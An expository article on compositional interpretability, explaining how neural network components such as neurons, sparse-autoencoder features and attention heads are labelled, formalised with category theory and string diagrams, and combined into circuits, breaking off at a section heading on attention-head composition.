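# Compositional Interpretability: Explaining a Neural Network Through How Its Parts Combine

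## Explaining a neural network one component at a time

Compositional interpretability tries to explain a neural network through its parts and how they combine, so that the behaviour of the whole follows from the explanation. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might work back from a finished program to its source code. Training produces a network's computation by adjusting its numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes that computation by hand, so there is no documentation of what any of the numbers is for.

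According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic long pursued this goal in two parts: breaking a model into components that people can interpret, and describing how those components interact to support behaviour. (The team has since moved much of its effort to shorter-term safety work.) The first part now has a fairly standard routine, which produces a component-by-component explanation, a set of descriptions of single components with no account of how they combine. The second part describes which component's output feeds which other component, and in what order.

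### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units of a layer are called neurons, and a neuron's output for a given input is its activation.

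Today's large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the transformer as a stack of layers around a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself and only carries the results of earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

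The network alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately and contains the neurons, typically four for each dimension of the residual stream. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a single MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A description of a neuron can therefore be about its input side, the things that make it active, or its output side, the vector it adds.

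### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious components to describe, and a short description works well for some of them. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore describe features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one concept, so it can be a mixture of many neurons.

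The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Such a network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

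A network with two dimensions for representing five features learns to store only the two most important ones, at right angles, if the features are active most of the time. If the features are sparse (rarely active), the network stores more of them, in directions that are no longer at right angles.

Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and zero bias, so that the features point in opposite directions. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is active, as with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, it recovers both values correctly. But if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. The arrangement works well only if the two features seldom occur together. Whether real networks mix features this much is disputed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language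 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found ordinary MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as learned features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, for instance one with 16,000 entries:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_pre) + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

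Here f lists how active each feature is, and the columns of W_d are the feature directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between them. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a few features to compute a layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct the input.

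A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one task, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. To test whether a component matters for the task, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its contribution or replace it with a neutral value. They then see how the output changes.

### Decomposition, description and validation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposition, description and validation. Researchers first split the network into components, which may be neurons, attention heads or SAE features. They then propose a description of what each component does and test whether it is right. A poor decomposition undermines the later steps, because a component that does two unrelated jobs can't be described both briefly and accurately.

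A description of a component can cover what activates it, what follows when it is active, or both. The standard method for describing features covers what activates them.

To label a component, a researcher runs a large body of text through the network, records the component's activation at every token, and keeps the passages where the activation is highest. A person or, more often now, a language model then reads these passages and proposes a label. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, one neuron responds to verbs of planning (plan, brainstorm, discuss), another to loud noises, and a third to the moral lesson at the end of a story.

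The passages that activate a component most strongly are a one-sided sample, though. A label that fits them may miss what the component does at lower activations. Another problem, which Shone and Dunlap (2026) list among the older complaints about neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, is that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses the one-sided sample by giving its labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples together with five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations.

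The simplest way to score a label is with a sorting task. In *Sparse Transformer*, the language model GPT-4o-mini sees only the label and 20 new examples, and sorts them into ten on which the neuron is active and ten on which it is inactive. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score over 100 random neurons was 0.866, in a network designed to keep most neurons at zero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report 95% accuracy for an ordinary large model on a similar task, where the contrasting examples are random text.

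A label is easy to pass when the negative examples are random text. If a neuron detects the word "Monday", the label "days of the week" will pass almost every such test, since few random passages contain "Tuesday". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder negative examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models write labels and test each other's rather than their own.

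Simulation is a more demanding test because it covers how strongly a feature activates as well as whether it does. A language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. None of these scores means much without knowing how it was produced. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores, so the difference between a 0.87 from one laboratory and a 0.70 from another may reflect how each ran its test more than the quality of the labels.

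### Labels from experiments

These methods all rely on existing passages. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns labelling into a series of experiments, with the language model GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 receives the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature, taken from Neuronpedia, a public site with automatic descriptions of features. It then writes four hypotheses about what the feature detects, and is instructed to include at least one about cases where the feature should not activate. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a new test sentence, and the system runs it through the model under study and measures the feature's activation.

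GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the result partly matches the prediction, GPT-5 revises the hypothesis, for example by narrowing it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis outright, GPT-5 can also keep it for the moment and try a different sentence to find out why the expected activation did not occur. Finally, it merges the accepted hypotheses into one description, which can include two unrelated triggers for the same feature.

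The experiments corrected Neuronpedia's description of one feature in layer 23 of the model Qwen3-4b. Neuronpedia had described the feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't", but its activation was zero when GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't". The feature detects the ending of "can't" and, apart from some spillover, little else. Looking at more strongly activating passages could not have exposed the mistake, because it concerned passages that do not activate the feature.

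Han and colleagues scored the descriptions on predictive accuracy, a simulation score like the one above, and generative accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature to more than half its highest level in the original ten passages. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.67, and predictive accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.68. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4b, generative accuracy rose only from 0.12 to 0.23, and predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65.

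A description can track a feature's activations in existing text fairly well even when fewer than a quarter of the sentences a model writes from it activate the feature. Starting with more hypotheses does not seem to solve this, since going from five to fifteen raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667. The sample is small, with ten random features from each of four layers per model.

### Logical formulas for single neurons

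Labels can be logical formulas instead of English sentences. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used such formulas to study, among other things, the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image network that recognises scenes. The test images were annotated pixel by pixel for 1,105 concepts, such as water, street, pink and headboard.

For each neuron they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its range over all the images. Then they measured how well the marked region M matched the region C that a concept covers, as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

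IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

This "intersection over union" is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. An earlier method, NetDissect, labeled each neuron with the single highest-scoring concept. Mu and Andreas combined concepts into formulas using AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so their program kept the ten best at each length, extended them by one concept, and repeated this up to a maximum length.

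For neuron 483, "water" alone scored 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16. Sometimes the longer formula corrected the label. NetDissect had labeled neuron 106 a bullring detector, with a score of 0.05, but a ten-concept formula that scored 0.17 showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with ten.

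That is a gain of two thirds, but from a low base. Even with the best formulas, the overlap between the formula's region and the neuron's averages only a tenth of the area the two cover together. Mu and Andreas also examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

The word "compositional" in Mu and Andreas's title describes the label given to a neuron. The explanation still covers one component, whereas an explanation that is compositional in the fuller sense must also include the connections between components. The AND NOT in the formula for neuron 483 is an operation on annotated regions of pictures. The search does not show that an earlier layer contains a detector for water or one for blue, or that neuron 483 subtracts one from the other. The network could produce the same activations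 in a different way. Mu and Andreas leave open how concepts combine between layers, and they warn that descriptions of neurons cannot by themselves establish causal chains from inputs to decisions.

To change the network's behaviour, they did need to know some of its connections. Their neurons were directly before the output, so they could read off the weight connecting each neuron to each type of scene. A neuron for water that is not blue contributed heavily to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the answer switched to "grotto", in several other networks as well. They used the formula to choose what to edit and the weight to work out which answer the edit would affect.

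### What a catalogue of components leaves out

Repeating the labelling routine for every neuron or feature produces a catalogue. Each entry records which inputs activate the component and how well the label predicts those activations, but not what the component does once activated.

A description of when a component activates can leave out much of what it does to the model's output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, when the text asks about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that the automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention the name John. *From Input to Output*, a paper from September 2026, gives a milder example, in which a feature may be active on words about cats but promote words like "cute" and "lovely" when researchers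 intervene on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note that features with clear activation descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on what the model does. Liu and Deng (2026) make a similar complaint about the standard pipelines in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, and use the network's weights and ablations to supply what they call the missing causal half.

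The catalogue would be much better if it also listed each component's effects on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes giving every feature an input description, an output description and a statement that links the two. Even then, the catalogue would not explain the computation, because most components affect the output only indirectly. They add a vector to the residual stream, and later components read parts of it through their own weights, together with whatever else the stream carries at that point.

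For example, the feature for "can't" is active on the "'t" when the previous token is "can". Only attention heads move information between positions, so some head must have moved information about the "can" one position forward before the feature could become active. Later components must then use the feature for it to have any effect. The catalogue may well have entries for all of these parts, but it doesn't connect the entries to one another.

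## What makes an explanation compositional

Suppose a small program has two components, f(x) = x + 1 and g(x) = 2x. On the input 3, running f and then g gives 8, while running g and then f gives 7. A complete and correct description of each component is therefore not enough to determine whether the program returns 8 or 7, because it doesn't include the order in which they run.

The same problem arises in the residual stream, even though components there only add to a running sum and addition doesn't depend on order. If f and g are in the same layer, both read the 3, and the sum becomes 3 + 4 + 6 = 13. If f is in an earlier layer, it raises the sum to 7, and g then reads 7 and adds 14, which makes 21. If g is in the earlier layer, the result is 19. The results differ because what a component adds depends on what earlier components have already written.

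### The principle of compositionality

Sentences work the same way. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so the difference in meaning must come from the arrangement. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, give the usual explanation, which is the principle of compositionality: the meaning of a complex phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how the phrase combines them. For example, the meaning of "the kitten sleeps quietly" depends on the meanings of "the kitten" and "sleeps quietly" and how they combine, and the meaning of each of those phrases depends on its words in the same way. Nefdt and Potts find precedents for the principle in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege and credit its modern form to Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians.

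An explanation of a neural network is compositional if its descriptions of the components and their connections are enough to derive the network's behaviour. It should also make it possible to trace a piece of behaviour back to the components that produce it. Linguists value compositionality because it helps explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. A compositional explanation of a language model would similarly let someone work out what the model would do with a new text, which matters because nobody can check it on every possible text.

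The principle is very permissive, though. It doesn't specify what the parts are, so "a lot of" can count as three words or as one fixed unit. According to Nefdt and Potts, it doesn't rule out any theory of meaning either, because any semantics can be encoded as a compositional one. Any network therefore has some compositional explanation, since treating the entire network as a single component satisfies the principle. Choosing a useful decomposition requires further standards.

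Behaviour that looks compositional is also weak evidence that the process behind it is compositional. Some speakers may work out the meaning of "better late than never" from its parts, while others have memorised it, and both use it correctly. Duneau (2025) makes a related distinction for AI models in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*. A model is syntactically compositional if its computation explicitly runs through the parts and rules of some syntax, and semantically compositional if its function has such a breakdown, even if no one has access to it.

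### When a list of parts is enough

Some properties of a whole don't depend on how its parts are organized. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called such properties aggregative and proposed four conditions for them. First, the property must stay the same when parts are rearranged or swapped for equivalent ones. Second, adding or removing parts may change the property in amount but not in kind. Third, the property must survive taking the whole apart and putting it back together. Fourth, no part may strengthen or weaken another part's contribution. The mass of a heap of stones meets all four conditions, unlike a clock's ability to keep time.

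A program made only of components like x + 1 and x + 5 has an aggregative effect. These two components raise any input by 6 in either order, and a third component, x + 2, would raise it by 2 more. If the program also includes a component that doubles its input, the effect is no longer aggregative, because x + 1 adds 2 to the final result if it runs before the doubling and 1 if it runs afterwards.

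Explaining each component separately can be enough when a property is aggregative. Otherwise, the explanation must also include how the components are arranged, though it can still be in terms of parts. Wimsatt regarded the failure of aggregativity as a kind of emergence, and he saw no conflict between this kind of emergence and reductive explanation.

A network can have aggregative and non-aggregative properties at once. The heads of one attention layer add the sum of their individual outputs to the residual stream, so their combined output is aggregative. The effect of that sum on the next token is generally not aggregative, because later components process it nonlinearly.

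### Compositional models

A formal definition has to separate how the components are connected from what they do. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), do this with category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose. A category consists of objects, processes that lead from one object to another, and a rule for running one process after another. Their categories also allow processes to run side by side.

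One can draw such processes as string diagrams. A wire stands for an object and a box for a process. Joining the output wire of one box to the input wire of another means running them in sequence, and placing boxes next to each other means running them in parallel. Special symbols stand for copying a wire and for discarding it. The program that runs f and then g looks like this, from left to right:

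number → [ f ] → number → [ g ] → number

A compositional model needs a list of basic wires and boxes, which Tull and colleagues call variables and generators. The model here has one variable, "number", and two generators, f and g, which each take one number and return one. The list can also include equations between diagrams.

One can build many diagrams from this list, such as f alone, f and then g, g and then f, or f three times in a row. All such diagrams form the structure category S, the syntax of the model. The boxes have no meaning yet, so nothing specifies that f adds one.

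The semantics category C contains the things that the marks could stand for. For ordinary neural networks, its objects are the spaces ℝⁿ, made up of lists of n real numbers, and its processes are functions between these spaces. Other choices of C contain probability distributions or the operations of a quantum computer.

A functor, written ·, links the two categories. It assigns an object of C to every variable and a process in C to every generator. In the example, "number" becomes ℝ, f becomes x + 1 and g becomes 2x. The functor has to preserve composition. If g ∘ f means "f first, then g", this requires

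g ∘ f = g ∘ f

and likewise for boxes side by side. Once each generator has a meaning, every diagram therefore has one too. This is the principle of compositionality in mathematical form, since the parts and the wiring fix the meaning of the whole.

We can now change either the diagram or the functions without changing the other. If f stands for x − 1, the same diagram turns 3 into 4 rather than 8. Similarly, a network's architecture provides a diagram and training chooses the functions for its boxes, so the learned numbers all belong to the semantics. The diagram can be fairly small. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) uses a related notation from physics in which diagrams translate directly into program code, and the diagram of the main components of the language model Steerling-8B takes 33 lines.

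The same network also has many diagrams, ranging from a single box to a diagram that shows every neuron separately.

### Interpretations and the commuting condition

The diagram and the functor describe a network exactly, but they don't yet explain it to anyone. For that, the parts need descriptions in human terms. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on Tull and colleagues' work and define a compositional interpretation as a pair of mappings into a collection H of terms that people understand. The first, I_S, starts from the syntax and gives each component a description. The second, I_C, starts from the semantics and describes what the functions do. The two must fit together:

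I_S = I_C ∘ ·

The mappings commute, which in mathematics means that two routes lead to the same result, here a description. For the component f, one route goes straight to the label on its box, such as "adds one". The other goes to the function that f stands for, x + 1, and then to a description of that function. If the box were labelled "adds one" but computed x − 1, the routes would lead to different descriptions, and the pair would not count as an interpretation.

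Gauderis and colleagues want both mappings because either one can mislead without the other. A label that nobody has checked against the component's function may be wrong, as Neuronpedia's label for the "can't" feature was. A description of the function alone covers what the model computes but not how.

Tull and colleagues' definition has a similar structure. They illustrate it with a small model that predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these two determine how wet the floor is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. An abstract interpretation names the variables and boxes, for instance "rain" or "sprinkler activation". A concrete interpretation also gives meaning to particular values, so that one value of the sprinkler variable means "on" and a rain value of 5 means 5 mm. Either interpretation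 may be partial, leaving some of the model unexplained. In a neural network, the inputs and outputs usually have a concrete interpretation, while the variables in between have neither kind.

### Compositional faithfulness

Commuting is a weak requirement because a description can be correct but almost uninformative. For example, "a mathematical function" correctly describes both f and g. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, compositional faithfulness, which means that each description must be detailed enough to rebuild the component it describes.

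Formally, there must be a reconstruction mapping I_C\*, which goes from human terms back to functions. Describing a component and then rebuilding it from the description should return the original function, up to a tolerance ε:

d(f, I_C\*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every component f

Here d measures how far apart two functions are. The explanation "adds one" passes with ε = 0, because anyone can write down x + 1 from it. "Adds a small number" passes only if ε is large, and "a mathematical function" fails.

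Compositional faithfulness is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the explanation to predict the same outputs as the model. If every reconstructed component is exact, connecting them according to the diagram gives back the whole model, so compositional faithfulness implies behavioural faithfulness. This is less certain when the components are approximate, because a small error in one component can grow in the components after it.

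The choice of d determines what the explanation has to get right. Researchers can measure the difference only on ordinary text or on the inputs for one task. Gauderis and colleagues also let d cover deliberately altered inputs, which test whether the description gets the component's causal role right.

Most entries in a catalogue of features would fail this test, because a description of when a component is active is not enough to rebuild it.

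### Two wirings of one function

The commuting condition has an awkward consequence. Running f and then g computes 2(x + 1), and running g and then f twice computes 2x + 1 + 1. Both equal 2x + 2, so the two programs give the same output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. On the input 3, the first program computes 4 and then 8, while the second computes 6, 7 and then 8. An explanation of how the programs work ought to distinguish them.

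Suppose that I_S and I_C are total functors, which means that they apply to every diagram and every function and preserve composition. The commuting condition then holds for whole diagrams as well as for single components. Let D₁ be the first program and D₂ the second. Because they compute the same function, D₁ = D₂, and therefore

I_S(D₁) = I_C(D₁) = I_C(D₂) = I_S(D₂)

The two programs receive the same explanation. Gauderis and colleagues object to this in post-hoc methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They write that these methods give the same explanation to two models that implement one function by different mechanisms. Yet they apply their own condition to the whole diagram when they prove a bound on explanation length. In a footnote they call complete functors the ideal and accept partial mappings only because some components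 are still unexplained.

Nefdt and Potts point out the same problem in linguistics. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, then later rules that work only on meanings can't depend on whether the kitten or the treat was the subject, because a theory no longer has access to a sentence's structure once it has replaced the sentence with its meaning.

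The problem goes away if the explanation of the whole is the labelled diagram rather than the single description I_S(D). "Add one, then double" and "double, then add one, then add one again" are different diagrams, even though they describe the same function. Each label then has to match the function in its box, but the two diagrams need not have the same explanation.

Tull and colleagues' definition works this way, since their two mappings only have to agree on variables and generators. They mention a version with functors and find it mathematically appealing, but they don't adopt it as their default because, for most models in explainable AI, the available human terms don't form a category. Their reason is practical, but the choice also keeps the two programs distinct. Compositional faithfulness also fits this reading, because its purpose is to recover each component and not only the overall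 function.

A finer semantics could instead include the intermediate values in a diagram's meaning. The first program would then stand for the sequence 3, 4, 8 and the second for 3, 6, 7, 8. Nefdt and Potts describe a similar move in linguistics, where sufficiently abstract meanings can include whatever structure the later rules need.

Tull and colleagues also attach variable names to a function or value before they interpret it, a precaution that Gauderis and colleagues' definition leaves out. Very different quantities in a neural network may all be real numbers, and if I_C depended only on the mathematical object ℝ, it would have to give "brightness" and "size" the same label. With the names attached, 0.5 can be a brightness in one place and a size in another. A mechanistic explanation can hardly do without these names, since components that compute the same function may play quite different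 roles depending on what feeds into them.

### Compositionally interpretable models

Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every variable and every generator in its diagram has an interpretation. The familiar examples are models that people already regard as transparent, such as a decision tree that predicts how many bikes a company will rent out on a given day. The tree first tests whether at most 400 days have passed since 2011. If so, it tests whether at most 100 have passed, and if not, it tests whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four outcomes has its own prediction. The diagram has a box for each test, so its components are the same ones a person would point to when explaining the tree.

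A linear model also qualifies if its inputs mean something. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products together with a constant b:

y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers usually call such a model interpretable only if few of its weights differ from zero, but Tull and colleagues treat size as separate from interpretability. In their view, a huge rule-based model is just as interpretable as a small one if every rule makes sense, although people may need a software tool to follow its decisions.

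A causal model consists of variables and the mechanisms by which some variables influence others. One of Tull and colleagues' examples covers age, social background, smoking and lung cancer. This model allows more kinds of reasoning than the linear model. Besides predicting who will fall ill, one can calculate what would happen if nobody smoked by replacing the mechanism behind smoking with a fixed value.

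Any neural network also defines a causal model of itself, in which its components are the variables. That model describes the network and not necessarily the world. Tull and colleagues discuss a rejected loan applicant who learns from the bank's system that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. This may be true of the system, but getting pets doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

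DisCoCirc, the paper's example from language processing, builds a separate diagram for every text. Each person or thing in the text has its own wire, and the words are boxes that update the model's representation of them. In "Alice likes Bob", the box for "likes" acts only on Alice's and Bob's wires. The grammar of the text determines the wiring, while the functions inside the boxes can be small neural networks or quantum circuits that the model learns from data.

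Duneau trained both versions to answer questions about very short stories, such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." Their scores were within 5% of each other on two tests of generalisation and at least 10% apart on a third. Duneau restricts the method to a fragment of language without idioms, composite nouns or words whose meaning depends on context. Outside that fragment, it is harder to say which parts and rules the diagram should have.

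### Three kinds of explanation from a diagram

If a model is compositionally interpretable, we can use its diagram to explain its behaviour. Tull and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

A no-influence argument shows that one thing cannot affect another because no path in the diagram connects them. In a DisCoCirc model of the text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the "hired" box acts on the wires for Alice and Bob, and then the "spoke to" box acts on the wires for Alice and Claire. To find out what Bob's final state depends on, we discard the final states of Alice and Claire. Discarding everything that comes out of the "spoke to" box has the same effect as discarding everything that goes into it, so the box can be removed. Only "hired" remains, and Claire's wire doesn't touch it. Bob's final state therefore cannot depend on Claire, whatever functions the model has learned.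 Claire's final state can depend on Bob, through Alice.

Few arguments of this kind apply to ordinary neural networks, because each layer typically connects everything to everything else. Transformers that generate text are one exception. Their attention heads use information only from the current and earlier positions, so a token cannot influence the processing at earlier positions. But many paths remain, and a diagram can't rule out an influence along any of them.

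In the second method, diagram surgery, one changes the diagram and observes the effect. Tull and colleagues' example is a recurrent neural network that reads a film review one word at a time, updating a single internal state. A classifier uses the final state to judge the review positive or negative. One can change the diagram to copy the state after every word and run the classifier on each copy. This shows how words such as "not" and "good" change the verdict, even though the state itself has no interpretation.

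Surgery can also replace a component, as researchers do when they ablate parts of a language model. The small program shows why interpreting an ablation requires knowing the wiring. If we replace f with a box that passes its input on unchanged, the result for the input 3 falls from 8 to 6 when f runs before g, but from 7 to 6 when f runs after g. f contributes 2 in the first wiring and 1 in the second, so an ablation measures a component's importance in its current place rather than a fixed property of the component.

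Rewrite explanations, the third kind, work like a proof. They start from equations between diagrams, and each step replaces a piece of the diagram with an equal piece until only the answer is left. In one example, the text is "Alice is with Bob in the garden" and the question is "where is Alice?". The equations state that if X is in or with Y, then the answer to "where is X?" is Y. Applying them reduces the text and the question to the location of the garden. The steps explain why the model gives this answer and guarantee that it does, provided the learned components satisfy the equations.

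The equations can come from the model's design or from a training objective that rewards the model for satisfying them, or researchers can discover them after training. They will often hold only approximately, in which case the conclusion is approximate too. Of the three methods, this one gives the strongest explanations but requires the most from the model, since every piece in the argument must have an interpretation. Tull and colleagues call their rewrite examples toy examples.

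### A diagram without an interpretation

Tull and colleagues say that a diagram alone does not make a neural network interpretable. Anyone can draw a network as a string diagram, with every neuron included, without learning what any neuron is for. Compositional structure, in their words, "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability". A transformer's diagram contains boxes for its attention heads, but the meaning of those boxes has to come from outside the diagram.

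Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers will be able to supply these meanings for networks that have already been trained. Finding them takes a lot of work, and a network need not use the same concepts as people. Some training techniques also tend to spread a concept over many components. For high-stakes decisions, Tull and colleagues would rather build a compositionally interpretable model from the start, even if this takes expert knowledge and a lot of effort.

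The point about effort is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because language models now write and test labels in bulk. The accuracy of Tigges and colleagues' neuron labels also suggests that many components are easier to describe than Tull and colleagues expected. But a complete interpretation would also need to describe each component's function, in terms that still make sense when one component feeds into the next.

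The definition leaves another question open, namely which terms count as human-friendly. Tull and colleagues leave this to the researcher or user.

### A definition by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of definition inadequate in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They say earlier proposals, including Tull and colleagues', provide neither a formal way to verify that a model is interpretable nor principles for designing one that is. They propose defining interpretability by four symmetries (transformations that preserve structure), and their definition includes the human user from the start.

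The first symmetry, inference equivariance, requires that the user can predict the model's outputs. Let P be the model and P_h the user's mental model of it. Two translations, τ_X and τ_Y, turn the model's inputs and outputs into terms that the user understands. For every input x, it must make no difference whether one runs the model and translates the result, or translates the input and lets the user predict:

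τ_Y(P(x)) = P_h(τ_X(x))

Checking this input by input is hopeless for all but the smallest models. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels already allow 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10³⁰. The second symmetry, information invariance, makes the check more manageable. It requires a much smaller summary Z of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. Once one knows Z, the full input X provides no further information about Y:

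I(Y; X | Z) = 0

It is then enough to check the user's predictions on the values of Z.

The remaining two symmetries concern the user's concepts and ways of reasoning. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean the same as the user's, so that "red" in the model covers what the user calls red. Similarly, a French translation must pair "black" with "noir" because both words apply to the same objects. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. If a user can only reason in linear terms, the model must be linear.

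This definition requires that a user be able to predict the model's outputs, which the compositional definition does not. A rule-based model with a million sensible rules is compositionally interpretable, but under the first symmetry it is not interpretable to a user who cannot predict its outputs. But the first symmetry alone doesn't distinguish mechanisms. Someone who thinks of both small programs as 2x + 2 will predict each of them perfectly without knowing which one adds before it doubles. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting a model's outputs isn't enough to understand its inside. Structural invariance narrows the class of models, but both programs compute the same linear formula, so a user who can reason about a class of such formulas can't tell from this which order of operations a program uses.

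Gauderis and colleagues answer that strict symmetries are a good guide for designing interpretable models but hard to apply to existing networks, which may not satisfy them. They argue that their own framework recovers a counterpart of each symmetry. Inference equivariance, for example, follows from the requirement that interpretations preserve composition. Their framework also treats interpretability as a matter of degree. But the version of the composition requirement that covers whole diagrams gives both small programs the same explanation.

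## How attention heads combine into an algorithm

The smallest well-understood example of transformer components working together is found in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of such a model how it repeats text from earlier in its input. It uses one attention head in each layer, and the second head depends on the output of the first.

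### Where a head looks and what it moves

At each position i, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream x_i: a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions j up to i into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

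The four matrices only matter in pairs:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

(Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit, although each is only a product of matrices within a single head.

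This split lets researchers study the two separately. They can run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

### Expanding the model into paths

A linear function can be multiplied out. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Let h stand for everything a head does to the stream when its attention weights are frozen, and I for leaving the stream unchanged. A one-layer model then computes

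W_U (I + Σh) W_E = W_U W_E + Σ W_U h W_E

Each term is a path from the input to the logits. The direct path W_U W_E bypasses the heads, so it predicts the next token from the current token alone, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

A path through an attention head links an earlier token, the current token and the predicted next token. For example, if the text contains "keep", a head can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But the head's attention to "keep" depends only on "keep" and the current token, and what it then adds to the prediction depends only on "keep". So it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

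With two layers, the expansion has an additional sum over pairs of heads:

W_U (I + Σh₂)(I + Σh₁) W_E = W_U W_E + Σ W_U h W_E + Σ W_U h₂h₁ W_E

If each of the two layers has 12 heads, there are 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. Each pair behaves like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads in a pair attend one token back, the pair attends two tokens back.

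### Composition through queries, keys and values

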